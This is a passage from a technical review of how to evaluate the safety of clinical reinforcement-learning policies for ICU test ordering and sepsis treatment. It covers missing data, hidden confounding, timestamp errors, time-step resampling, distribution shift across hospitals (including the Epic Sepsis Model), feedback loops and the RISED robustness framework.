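A policy can pass all four checks and still be dangerous. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, had already described several other problems with the AI Clinician. It bases each recommendation only on the patient's current state, so it could suggest a sudden change in vasopressor dose that a clinician would avoid. It can't account for unrecorded fluid losses and might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. It might also act on a blood result that a clinician would dismiss as a sampling error.

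None of these is among the four hazards. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that many hazards remain, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs, and they propose adding more in later rounds. The reduction reported in the AI Clinician study therefore applies only to the four specified hazards and doesn't measure the safety of the policy as a whole.

Later work by Hagiwara and colleagues also considers the clinician's interpretation and trust, which the four dosing hazards leave out. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose reviewing individual failures after they happen, much as surgeons discuss deaths and complications. Reviewers record what triggered each failure, how the system or workflow produced the risk, how it affected care, and what the hospital will change. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications across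 five illustrative cases, but both had helped write the framework, so other hospitals may find it harder to apply consistently.

Such reviews could add rows to a hazard table, including the omissions that the antibiotic teams overlooked. To review an ordering policy this way, a hospital would need to store every "do not order" recommendation, with the data and forecast behind it, from the first day of testing. Otherwise these recommendations may leave no trace, unlike test orders, which appear in the patient's record.

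## Failures that start in the patient records

Hospital records do not show the tests that clinicians chose not to order. They also omit many of the reasons for clinicians' decisions and sometimes give the wrong time for an event. A policy trained on these records can learn the errors, and a test set drawn from the same records usually contains them too.

### What a missing result means

Ji and colleagues count 4.6 million heart rate measurements in the MIMIC-IV data, but only 157,000 for lactate and 29,000 for troponin. Monitors measure heart rate continuously, whereas a clinician has to order a lactate test. A missing lactate result is therefore informative, and often means that the patient looked well.

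Data are missing at random if, among patients with the same recorded information, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. For example, clinicians might order lactate mainly when the recorded blood pressure is low. An analyst can then use blood pressure to estimate the missing lactates from the measured ones. Data are missing not at random if the chance still depends on the missing value after accounting for everything on record. This happens when a nurse notices cold, mottled skin and asks for a lactate, but nobody writes down the observation.

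Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records. Of these, 200 have a lactate of 6 mmol/L, which is dangerously high, and 800 have a normal lactate of 1. Clinicians at the bedside can partly tell the two groups apart, so they test 80% of the first and 20% of the second.

| Patients | Number | With high lactate | Share high | Average lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 320 | 160 | 50% | 3.5 |
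| Not tested | 680 | 40 | 6% | 1.3 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 2.0 |

A learner that assumes the data are missing at random treats the tested patients as representative of the untested ones. It estimates that 340 of the 680 untested patients had a high lactate, when only 40 did. If it recommends a test whenever the estimated chance of a high result exceeds 10%, it will recommend testing all 680, an average of 17 tests for each high result found.

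The same assumption can also lead to omitted tests. If ExOSITO fills the gaps with the average of the measured lactates, the 40 untested patients with a lactate of 6 all appear to have a steady 3.5. The forecast will probably be steady too, so the reward for the information from a lactate test will be small. The rules offer limited protection, because an average haemoglobin won't trigger a rule such as "haemoglobin below 7".

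Ji and colleagues write that they assume their data are missing at random in order to mitigate the effect of missing values, but an assumption can't do that. The assumption would justify estimating a missing lactate from the patient's other measurements, but filling gaps with averages doesn't take advantage of it.

Statistical methods for data that are missing not at random need assumptions of their own. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, consider missing rewards, such as quality-of-life scores from patients who felt too ill to fill in the questionnaire. They use the patient's next recorded state to recover the average reward. This works only if recording the reward has no separate effect on that next state. Blood tests would often break this condition, because a doctor who sees a high lactate treats the patient, which changes the next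 state.

A hospital can check how much the filled-in values affect the policy's recommendations by changing them. The team raises every filled-in lactate by 1, 2 and then 4 mmol/L, reruns the policy each time and counts the recommendations that change. If many change, the policy depends on numbers that nobody measured. The check can't show which numbers are right or reveal bias that training has already built into the policy.

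Measuring some of the missing values is more informative. A hospital with ethical approval could run omitted tests on leftover blood from a random selection of patients. This would work for creatinine, but less well for lactate, which keeps rising in stored blood unless staff handle the sample specially. It would also miss patients who had no blood drawn that day.

### Patients left out of the training data

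ExOSITO's main cohort includes only cases with at least five test results in the 24 hours after the decision. Inclusion therefore depends on what clinicians did later, and the cohort excludes cases in which they ordered too few tests.

A policy that cut testing to four results a day would therefore create patients unlike any in its main training set, because after two days each would have eight results in the past 48 hours, and the cohort also requires at least ten. The table below compares the main MIMIC-IV cohort with the two looser ones that Ji and colleagues tried. "Extra" means tests that no rule required and no physician ordered.

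| Minimum results: past 48 hours, next 24 | Cost of rule-required tests | Missed by physicians | Missed by ExOSITO | Extra tests by ExOSITO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5 (main cohort) | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 5, 3 | 0.24 | 1.18 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 1, 0 | 0.18 | 1.12 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

ExOSITO misses fewer rule-required tests as the requirements loosen, but the rules also require far fewer tests. Some of that drop must reflect lower need, because clinicians order fewer tests for patients who are less ill. Some may be an artefact, because many rules need a recent result before they can fire. If a patient's haemoglobin has dropped to 6 but nobody has measured it, the haemoglobin rule doesn't fire, so leaving out the blood count may not count as a miss. The published figures can't separate the two explanations.

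The cohorts also leave out ICU stays shorter than 12 hours and stays with fewer than five tests. Some of the excluded patients were probably well enough to leave quickly, and others died soon after they arrived. The software would still give advice about patients like them unless someone programmed it to refuse.

Before a trial, the team can apply the inclusion rules to everyone who was in its ICU during a recent month. It should count the patient-days that the rules exclude, run the policy on those days and have clinicians read the recommendations. The exercise shows how often the policy would be used outside its training cohort. It can't show how many omitted tests would have been abnormal, because the excluded patients have the fewest results to check against.

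### Patients for whom clinicians withheld treatment

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both what clinicians did and how things turned out. Ji and colleagues assume that there are none. In their notation, where *X* is the patient's recorded state, *T* is the order that clinicians placed and *Y(t)* is the usefulness that an order *t* would have had:

Y(t) ⊥ T | X, for every order t

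The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Among patients with the same record, the order that clinicians chose must carry no further information about how useful any order would have been. This assumption fails if a nurse notices mottled skin and the observation influences the order but isn't in the record. Ji and colleagues defend their list of variables as comprehensive but concede that unobserved confounding is inevitable in an ICU.

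When a patient is dying, the clinicians and family may agree to move to comfort care, stopping the drugs that support blood pressure and concentrating on relieving distress. Lactate is often very high by then, so the records show a high lactate followed by a falling dose of these drugs, and may not include the decision that explains it. A policy trained on these records could learn to respond to high lactate with less treatment, even when clinicians are trying to save the patient.

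Ren and Liao (2026) call this failure toxic mimicry in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. They cite a review in which the share of ICU deaths that followed withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84%, so the size of the problem probably varies widely between hospitals.

Ren and Liao trained two policies on the records of sepsis patients in MIMIC-III to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressors. MedDT learns to imitate clinicians, and its inputs include the doses they gave earlier. HCT-RL doesn't receive earlier doses. Its training gives more weight to doses that were unusual for the patient's condition, and discourages high estimates of the value of doses that the data don't support.

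The researchers then altered the records of test patients and checked whether each policy's doses moved in the direction that sepsis guidelines imply.

| Alteration | Expected response | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random noise to creatinine | Little change in dose | Average change 0.060 | Average change 0.032 |
| Set lactate to 15 levels, from low to very high | More treatment | About 15% less at moderate to high levels, then a partial recovery | A steady rise, to about 10% more |
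| Lower the blood pressure, first alone and then with a rising heart rate and lactate | A steeper rise in vasopressor dose in the second case | Almost the same rise in both | A steeper rise in the second case |

MedDT scored better on the usual measures. Its mean squared error in reproducing clinicians' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its estimated value was slightly higher, at 65.3 against 63.4. This makes sense because a policy that copies clinicians closely will also copy their decisions to withdraw treatment. When Ren and Liao applied the policies without retraining to MIMIC-IV, which comes from the same Boston hospital, MedDT gave less vasopressor for low blood pressure with other signs of shock than for low blood pressure alone. They did not report the lactate audit on that dataset.

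The lactate audit is good evidence that MedDT responds in the wrong direction, but weaker evidence that comfort care is the reason. Ren and Liao had no labels for comfort care, so they inferred the cause. They could have tested this inference by identifying likely comfort-care cases from the notes, removing them and retraining. HCT-RL differs from MedDT in several ways, so the comparison can't show which difference helped. The lactate figures come from one training run of each policy. The figures also combine fluid and vasopressor doses, so they don't support the abstract's more specific claim that MedDT reduced vasopressors.

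Another objection to the creatinine audit is that Ren and Liao treat creatinine as irrelevant to these doses. Creatinine is a marker of kidney function, and a clinician may reasonably give less fluid to a patient whose kidneys are failing.

Comfort care could also mislead an ordering policy, because clinicians usually stop routine blood tests when it begins. The variables that Ji and colleagues list for ExOSITO don't include the goals of care. Because their utility function isn't estimated from patient outcomes, confounding would enter through its penalty for tests that nobody ordered or required. In records of dying patients, that penalty trains the policy to omit tests for patients whose circulation is failing. The propensity model would also learn that sparse orders are normal for such patients.

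Some of the rules would counteract this, such as the one that requires a lactate test when blood pH is below 7.3. The main cohort also requires at least five results in the next day, which probably excludes many comfort-care cases. The loosest cohort has no such minimum, so it would include them.

### Checking for hidden reasons

A hospital can adapt Ren and Liao's audit to a policy that orders tests. The team takes real records, lowers the blood pressure and raises the lactate step by step, and checks that the policy doesn't order fewer tests as the patient gets sicker. This works only where clinicians agree on whether a change in a measurement should lead to more tests or fewer. Altering one measurement at a time can produce combinations that no real patient would have, and an odd response to such a record may not matter.

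Chart review can uncover reasons for clinicians' decisions that were missing from the policy's inputs. The team samples cases in which the policy would have omitted a test that clinicians ordered or added one that they didn't. Clinician reviewers read the full notes, ideally without knowing which choice was the policy's, and record what explains the difference. If the notes for many of the added tests mention comfort care, the policy needs that information or should not run for those patients.

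Reviewers can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down. If they read only cases where the clinician and the policy disagreed, they will also miss mistakes that both made, such as leaving out the same test. The sample should therefore include some cases where the two agreed.

For reasons that left no trace, the team can calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose that, among patients with similar records, 12% of those who had a repeat lactate died, against 10% of those who did not. The ratio is 1.2, and somebody concludes that the test can safely be left out. But suppose some patients looked unwell in a way that nobody recorded, and that this tripled their risk of death whether or not they had the test. If *p₁* is the share of tested patients who looked unwell and *p₀* the share of untested patients, the hidden factor alone would produce a ratio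 of:

B = (1 + 2p₁) / (1 + 2p₀)

With *p₁* at 50% and *p₀* at 20%, B is 2.0 divided by 1.4, or about 1.43. Dividing the observed ratio of 1.2 by 1.43 gives a corrected ratio of 0.84, which is a 16% lower risk of death for tested patients, so the evidence no longer supports leaving the test out. The team can ask bedside staff whether a gap between 20% and 50% is believable. The calculation can't show whether the factor exists or validate ExOSITO's utility function, which doesn't use deaths, but it can test a claim from past records that omitted tests did no harm.

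### When a result became available

Each blood result has several recorded times. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) lists the times of the order, planned collection, actual collection, preliminary result and final result. The guide recommends using the result time for a model's inputs, because nobody could have read the result earlier. It recommends using the collection time to decide when a patient became ill, because the blood reflects the patient's condition at that moment. A positive microbiology result often arrives more than a day after collection.

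MIMIC stores two times for each laboratory result: "charttime", which is usually when staff took the sample, and "storetime", which is when the result became available to clinicians. Ji and colleagues arranged their data by the time of each event, but don't specify which time they used. Suppose the policy runs at 08:00, and a sample taken at 07:40 shows a high lactate, but the result isn't available until 08:30. If the training data use charttime, the policy learns to rely on a result it won't have in practice.

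How much this matters depends on the data. *EarlyDx* (2026) compared the two conventions for a model that lists diagnoses for emergency patients. Using the time of availability removed 2.7% of laboratory results and 19.3% of radiology reports, and changed the model's predictions for 11.7% of visits. The model's F1 score, which combines missed and false diagnoses on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.546 to 0.512.

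Backdated diagnoses can do far more damage. *EHR2Trace* (2026) reports an experiment on 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients that measured how well models ranked patients who had an outcome above those who did not. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained with backdated diagnoses scored 0.965 on histories that contained the same error, but 0.642 on histories limited to what was available at the time. A model trained on correctly timed histories scored 0.829, so the error had inflated the first model's score while making its actual performance worse.

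An ordering policy that uses 48 hours of blood results is probably closer to the *EarlyDx* case, because most routine results come back quickly. But the affected results are the newest, which matter most when a patient is getting worse.

In a timestamp audit, the team picks a sample of past decisions and reconstructs what a clinician could have seen on screen at the time of each one. It then reruns the policy on that information and counts the recommendations that change. The stored times may be wrong, since some systems overwrite the original time when someone edits an entry. The times recorded for bedside observations are also imprecise. According to MIMIC's documentation, staff often chart a measurement made at 04:23 as 04:00, which can reverse the order of two events within the hour.

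A policy can pass this audit and still depend on a clinician having noticed the problem first. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that an order prompted by suspected deterioration may already be visible in the data when someone consults a model. ExOSITO's inputs include scans and changes in treatment, so it might recommend a lactate test just after a doctor has raised the vasopressor dose. The advice would be correct but of little use. To check for this, the team can rerun the policy on data from before the first sign of suspicion in the chart. The check can't account for suspicions that staff discussed at the bedside but never recorded.

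### Fitting irregular care into regular steps

Clinicians act when something happens, while most learning methods expect decisions at regular intervals. Researchers therefore divide each stay into blocks, often of four hours in sepsis work, and combine the data within each block. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies that learned policies from past records and found that 43 had put the data into regular steps.

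Grouping records into time blocks makes it hard to tell whether a measurement came before or after a dose. If the policy learns from measurements and doses in the same block, a reading taken after a dose can appear to have prompted it. Researchers often avoid this by pairing each dose with measurements from the previous block, but this can create the opposite error. Suppose a nurse measures a high glucose at 08:30 and a doctor raises the insulin at 08:40, within the same block. The glucose reading that prompted the change then looks like a consequence of it.

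Frost and colleagues looked for this second error in MIMIC-IV patients on insulin infusions. When a glucose measurement and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same block, the processed data reversed their order in over 70% of cases. Longer blocks made the problem worse, and averaging also hid episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

The researchers tested whether this harms a policy in a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients. A trained program acted as a competent clinician, and decisions came at irregular intervals. The researchers trained three kinds of policy on the original data and on versions with regular time steps, then had each policy treat the virtual patients. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. Evaluation using the blocked records did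 not reveal this, and predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved.

These figures may not carry over to an ICU, although the reversed glucose and insulin pairs came from real patients. The simulator has far fewer variables than a real patient's record. It also spaced decisions at random, whereas clinicians tend to act sooner when a patient is deteriorating.

Evidence from sepsis is less clear. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained policies on 18,377 MIMIC-III stays using steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and paired the observations in each step with the treatment given in the next. They scored policies by estimated survival; clinicians scored 94.1. On test data with one-hour steps, their more stable type of policy scored 95.8 when trained on one-hour steps, 96.3 on two-hour steps and 93.3 on eight-hour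 steps. The four-hour policy scored highest, at 97.6, but its estimate was based on too few comparable patients to be reliable.

Sun and Tang favour steps of one or two hours, but their confidence intervals overlap, and all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9 on test data with four-hour steps. The ranking changed with their other type of policy. These results are better evidence that the step size needs testing than that any particular size is best. Sun and Tang also had to drop trajectories shorter than eight hours to compare the same patients throughout, so the longest step partly determined who was in the study.

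Developers can instead keep the natural timing. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) presents a dataset of 376,310 insulin decisions from 12,209 patients, with a decision point at every glucose measurement because that is when a clinician would most likely ask for dosing advice. This approach doesn't transfer directly to test ordering. A decision to skip a blood test produces no measurement to mark the time, so the developer would need another event to mark it, such as the morning ward round.

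A team evaluating a policy with fixed time steps can move the step boundaries by an hour, try a shorter step, retrain, and compare the recommendations for the same patients at the same moments. Large differences mean the recommendations depend on an arbitrary choice of time steps. Close agreement is weaker evidence, because every version may have put the same events in the wrong order.

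## Distribution shift between hospitals, over time and after deployment

A policy fitted to accurate, correctly timed records can still fail when it is used with patients or practices unlike those in the records. A distribution shift is any difference between a policy's training data and the data it receives in use. A shift can arise when a hospital adopts a policy from elsewhere, when its equipment or treatment habits change, or when the policy's advice alters which tests staff order. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that ExOSITO doesn't account for distribution shift.

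### Three kinds of shift

Let X be what the record shows about a patient and Y the outcome a model predicts, such as septic shock or tomorrow's haemoglobin. The probability of seeing a given record together with a given outcome can be split in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

In covariate shift, the mix of records P(X) changes, but a given record still implies the same outcome. A run of older patients, measured on the same laboratory analyser, would come close to this. A new analyser that reads potassium 0.3 mmol/L higher than the old one also changes P(X), but the shift isn't purely covariate, because a reading of 5.0 now means what 4.7 used to mean. Recorded potassium rises although the patients are the same, and more of them cross the limit of 5 at which ExOSITO's rules require electrolyte tests.

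In label shift, the frequency of the outcome, P(Y), changes, but patients with the outcome look the same as before. In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) found septic shock in 31.3% of patients in their Utrecht cohort, against 23.3% in MIMIC-III. If that were the only difference, the odds of shock for any given record would be 1.5 times as high in Utrecht, and a predicted risk of 20% based on MIMIC-III should be 27% in Utrecht. The timing of shock also differed significantly between the cohorts, so the shift was not limited to P(Y).

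The third kind, often called concept shift, is a change in P(Y | X). Suppose an ICU used to transfuse patients whose haemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL and now waits until it falls below 7. A patient at 8 used to receive blood and have a higher value the next day, but now receives none, and their haemoglobin may gradually fall. ExOSITO's forecast model would still predict a rise and display it to the clinician.

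These kinds of shift need different remedies. For pure covariate shift, a developer can retrain on the old records and give more weight to patients who resemble the new ones. For pure label shift, adjusting the predicted probabilities is often enough. When the relation itself has changed, no weighting of the old records gives the right answer, and the hospital needs new data.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

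The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example of a clinical model that performed worse in new hospitals than its developer had reported. It produces a risk score, and clinicians decide how to act on it. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually evaluate such scores by AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients with the condition above those without it (0.5 is no better than chance). According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic's own studies at three sites found AUROCs ranging from 0.76 to 0.83.

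In 2021, Wong and others tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations. According to *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed 67% of sepsis cases, and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites 12% as the share of alerts that were correct. At those rates, staff would have had to assess about 6,900 patients to find about 830 with sepsis.

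Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external tests of the first version. In the meta-analysis of three studies, with a combined cohort of 922,754, the pooled result was 0.65. Heterogeneity was 99.7%, so chance explains almost none of the variation between sites.

Distribution shift probably explains only part of the shortfall. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also point to the use of antibiotics as an input and to the outcome labels. The choice of label can change measured performance a good deal. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored one model on the same 198,494 hospital encounters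 under three standard definitions of sepsis. AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different type of model and lets each hospital retrain it on local records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Because Epic changed several things at once, we can't tell from this study how much of the improvement came from local retraining.

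The comparison may also slightly overstate the second version's performance. Its alerts were live, while the first version ran silently. The study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt clinicians to order both, so it could help bring about the outcome it predicted. The effect was probably small. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, and Dutta and colleagues obtained 0.89 under the same general definition when they ran the second version without showing clinicians the scores.

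Retraining didn't make the scores interchangeable between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. ExOSITO's cut-off of 0.5 for ordering a test also needs to be checked at each hospital.

Performance also differed within a single health system. Dutta and colleagues' model predicted sepsis in the next eight hours with an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in ICUs. A hospital-wide figure would therefore be misleading for an ICU. The team trained the model on encounters from early 2023 and tested it between March and August 2024. Performance did not decline from week to week, but less than six months is too short to rule out slow change.

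By August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, according to Epic's figures.

### Moving a policy to another hospital

Retraining a model on local data can recover much of the performance it loses at a new hospital. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a model for postpartum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after birth) that Kovacheva and others tested on 87,662 deliveries outside its original setting. The model had performed well before, but its AUROC on these deliveries was 0.60. Refitting it to local data raised the AUROC to 0.75. Evidently the inputs were still informative, but the original model combined them in a way that didn't suit the new hospital.

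Ji and colleagues trained one policy on records from Boston and another on Swiss records from Bern, but did not test either policy in the other city. They regard the similar results as support for the method's generalisability. The results suggest that the training procedure works in both places, but not whether the Boston policy is safe in Bern, which a hospital buying a finished policy needs to know.

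The two policies can't be swapped as they are, because the Boston data have 71 columns and the Bern data 73 (an appendix says 79), and the hospitals name antibiotics differently. Ji and colleagues leave testing a swap for later work. They describe the risk in new patient groups as "catastrophic forgetting", which normally means that a network loses earlier learning when it is retrained. This could happen if Bern retrained the Boston policy. If Bern used the policy unchanged, the danger would instead be that what the policy had learned was wrong for Bern.

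Refitting a policy on local data can also teach it local ordering habits, a risk that doesn't arise with risk scores, which learn from outcomes. ExOSITO learns partly from local orders, because these define the maximum set of tests and train the propensity model. If a hospital's clinicians rarely repeat lactate tests, the refitted policy would tend to recommend repeats rarely, except where a rule intervenes.

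*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that the AI Clinician assigns each patient to one of 750 states before suggesting a dose. The states were derived from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, whose records date from 2001 to 2012. If a hospital used this policy in its emergency department, where patients have just arrived and have few test results, it would still assign each patient to one of the 750 states, however poor the match. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns that evaluations of reinforcement-learning policies for sepsis may not carry over to other settings or to later practice.

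### When the policy changes its own inputs

A policy can also cause a shift itself. In the earlier lactate example, repeated omissions left ExOSITO's 48-hour window with only an average value.

The next table follows an invented patient with liver disease whose blood is clotting more and more slowly, which raises the INR. The policy runs at 08:00 each day, and the last INR was measured at 07:00 on Monday. Suppose the average INR used to fill an empty window is 1.3.

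| Morning | Age of last INR | INR in the policy's input | True INR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 hour | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Tuesday | 25 hours | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Wednesday | 49 hours | 1.3 (filled in) | 2.4 |
| Thursday | 73 hours | 1.3 (filled in) | 2.9 |

On Monday and Tuesday, an INR test is expensive and, because the forecast is steady, would earn little reward for information. But one of the training rules requires an INR whenever the last value was above 1.6. The policy misses some rule-required tests, so suppose it omits this one on both days and the clinician agrees. By Wednesday, the 1.9 has left the window, so the rule no longer calls for a test. From then on, the true INR could reach any level without changing this part of the input.

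A fall in haemoglobin from bleeding may interrupt the loop, or a clinician may order the test anyway. The policy may also have learned to request an INR after a two-day gap, if clinicians in the training data often did so. But a gap that the policy created doesn't mean the same thing as one in the training data.

Suppose 100 patients in a unit had gone two days without an INR test before deployment. Only 5 had a raised INR, because clinicians kept testing anyone with liver disease. The policy then stops testing another 20 patients whose INR is raised but steady. Now 25 of 120 untested patients have a raised INR, or 21% instead of 5%. The policy's inputs for untested patients look the same as before, so the policy has changed how the record relates to the outcome.

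Retraining on the new records would make this worse. The rule can't trigger without a recent INR, and clinicians who followed the advice didn't order the test. Both the minimum and maximum sets then mark the test as unnecessary, so the utility function penalises ordering it. The propensity model would also assign such orders a low probability.

The usual measures could improve while this happens. Cost and the number of missed rule-required tests would fall, and forecast error might fall too. In Ji and colleagues' MIMIC-IV cohorts, the forecast model's mean squared error was 0.027 for the most heavily tested patients and 0.018 for the cohort with the loosest testing requirement. That cohort had more missing values filled in with an average, which is easy to predict.

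Deploying a policy can also make other software less accurate. Dutta and colleagues found that the sepsis model's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Earlier predictions are harder anyway, but the model may also depend on lactate orders or their results. If so, an ordering policy that delayed lactate tests could weaken the sepsis alert even if the alert itself had not changed.

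A hospital can look for these loops before deployment by replaying old cases:

1. Choose patients whose clinicians tested them every day.
2. Run the policy for the first day. If it omits a test, delete that result from the inputs for later days.
3. Repeat for each following day, and record how long the policy takes to order the test again.
4. Look up the deleted results and count the dangerous ones.

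The last step is possible because the records contain the results that the policy would not have had. The replay probably overestimates the policy's performance, because the recorded treatments still reflect those results. For example, if a doctor gave plasma for a high INR, the policy's input includes the plasma even when the INR is withheld. The replay also can't supply a result for a test that the policy selects but no clinician ordered.

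The simplest safeguard is a limit on how long each test can go unrepeated. Cheng and colleagues' earlier policy had such a limit, adding an order after any 24 hours without a recommendation. Developers can also give the policy the last measured value, however old, along with its age. The replay is still needed with both measures, because a limit of three days may be too long for one patient and needlessly short for another.

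Little is known about how often such feedback loops occur in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the problems that emerge once clinical AI is in use. The review found only 18 eligible studies of systems after development, and few of them examined live use directly.

### Testing on later years, other sites and subgroups

A random test set comes from the same hospital and years as the training set, so it can't reveal a shift between hospitals or over time. Ji and colleagues used MIMIC-IV records from 2008 to 2019 and describe no split by date. The public release disguises exact dates but places each patient in a three-year period, so a team could train on the earlier periods and test on the last one.

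Testing across sites takes more work because the team has to reduce both datasets to their shared columns, in the same units, and then make three comparisons. Running the Boston policy in Boston with only the shared columns shows how much the missing columns matter. Running it in Bern shows how much performance drops with the move. Training a new policy in Bern on the same columns shows how much of that drop refitting can recover. All the Bern results should be scored with rules that Bern's clinicians accept, or the test will measure agreement with Canadian and American habits.

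Averages from either test can hide poor performance on the patients who matter most. In Dutta and colleagues' study, AUROC was 0.95 for patients whom triage nurses had classed as less urgent but 0.74 for those needing immediate attention. An ordering policy needs similar breakdowns, for example by type of ICU, kidney failure and vasopressor use, with missed and extra tests counted separately for each group.

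To test what happens when a data feed stops, the team blanks one input column at a time, such as urine output or blood pH, and reruns the policy on the same patients. If ExOSITO fills the blank with an average without warning and stops recommending a needed test, the software should instead raise an error when that input is missing.

### RISED and its flip rates

RISED, the framework by Bellibatlu and colleagues, turns several of these checks into tests with a pass mark. One measures how often a small change to the inputs reverses a yes-or-no decision:

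flip rate = patients whose decision changes ÷ all patients

RISED requires this rate, averaged over a set of alterations, to be below 5%. A second test requires AUROC in the best and worst subgroups to differ by no more than 0.05. A third moves the decision threshold from 0.5 to various points between 0.1 and 0.9, and requires that no more than 10% of patients change classification at any of them. A model passes a test if the whole 95% confidence interval is within the limit, fails if the whole interval is outside it, and otherwise gets an inconclusive result. The framework also checks speed and the consistency of explanations.

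Bellibatlu and colleagues applied RISED to seven datasets. NHIS, NHANES and BRFSS are US national health surveys.

| Dataset | AUROC | Flips from altered inputs | Subgroup gap | Largest flip from moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients | 0.961 | 6.4%, fail | 0.059, inconclusive | 19.9%, fail |
| Heart disease, 1989 | 0.867 | 7.8%, inconclusive | 0.118, inconclusive | 34.4%, fail |
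| Diabetes, 1999–2008 | 0.636 | 0.04%, pass | 0.262, fail | 49.1%, fail |
| NHIS 2023, diabetes | 0.839 | 1.7%, pass | 0.183, fail | 32.5%, fail |
| NHIS 2024, heart disease | 0.836 | 1.1%, pass | 0.328, fail | 22.5%, fail |
| NHANES 2021–2023, diabetes | 0.964 | 2.7%, pass | 0.075, inconclusive | 9.8%, inconclusive |
| BRFSS 2024, heart disease | 0.767 | 3.6%, pass | 0.233, fail | 64.2%, fail |

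The table supports the point that a model can have a good AUROC and still show large differences between groups. Some of the gaps are unstable, though. The NHIS 2024 test set had only about 14 people in one racial group, and excluding groups of fewer than 30 reduces the gap from 0.328 to 0.221, which is still a fail.

The threshold test is harder to defend. Its result depends heavily on how common the condition is. In the BRFSS data, where 21% of people had heart disease, a useless model that gave everyone a risk of 21% would score 100%, because lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would flag everyone. In a population with an average risk of 5%, a model that gave everyone a risk of 5% would score 0% and pass. Hospitals would also rarely move a threshold that far. On the synthetic patients, a move of five percentage points changed about 2% of decisions.

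The framework's main example of a lost input is the 2024 BRFSS survey, which dropped its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute the 64.2% figure to this change. But they compare BRFSS with other surveys, and heart disease was nearly three times as common in the BRFSS data as in NHIS 2024, which weakens the example. A better test would delete the answers to those two questions from one dataset and score the same people with and without them.

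The low flip rates also need careful interpretation. The diabetes model's 0.04% may mean only that very few patients scored near 0.5, where a small change could reverse the decision. Flip rates also depend on which alterations the team chooses. Bellibatlu and colleagues mostly used random noise and rescaled ages, and they recommend that hospitals use real changes instead, such as a switch from mg/dL to mmol/L. Switching units would directly test the unit problem in ExOSITO's rules.

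RISED handles yes-or-no classifiers with a known outcome, and an ordering policy makes ten decisions with no recorded right answer. A plain flip rate can also conceal harmful omissions. Suppose a policy orders lactate on 100 of 1,000 patient-days, and a change of units makes 20 of those orders disappear. The flip rate for lactate is 2%, and averaged over all ten tests it may be only 0.2%. Both would pass. A more useful measure for each test is:

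lost orders = orders that disappear after the change ÷ orders before the change

Here it is 20%. The team should then read the 20 cases, since a flip rate cannot show whether an omission would have mattered. It should also calculate confidence intervals by patient rather than by day, because several days from one patient are not independent.

Each flip-rate test also covers only one decision, so a policy could pass every test and still enter the INR loop, which develops over several days. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that they set their pass marks by convention and that nobody has yet validated the framework with deployment teams. Their confidence intervals don't account for types of patients missing from the test data.

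### Declining to advise on unfamiliar patients

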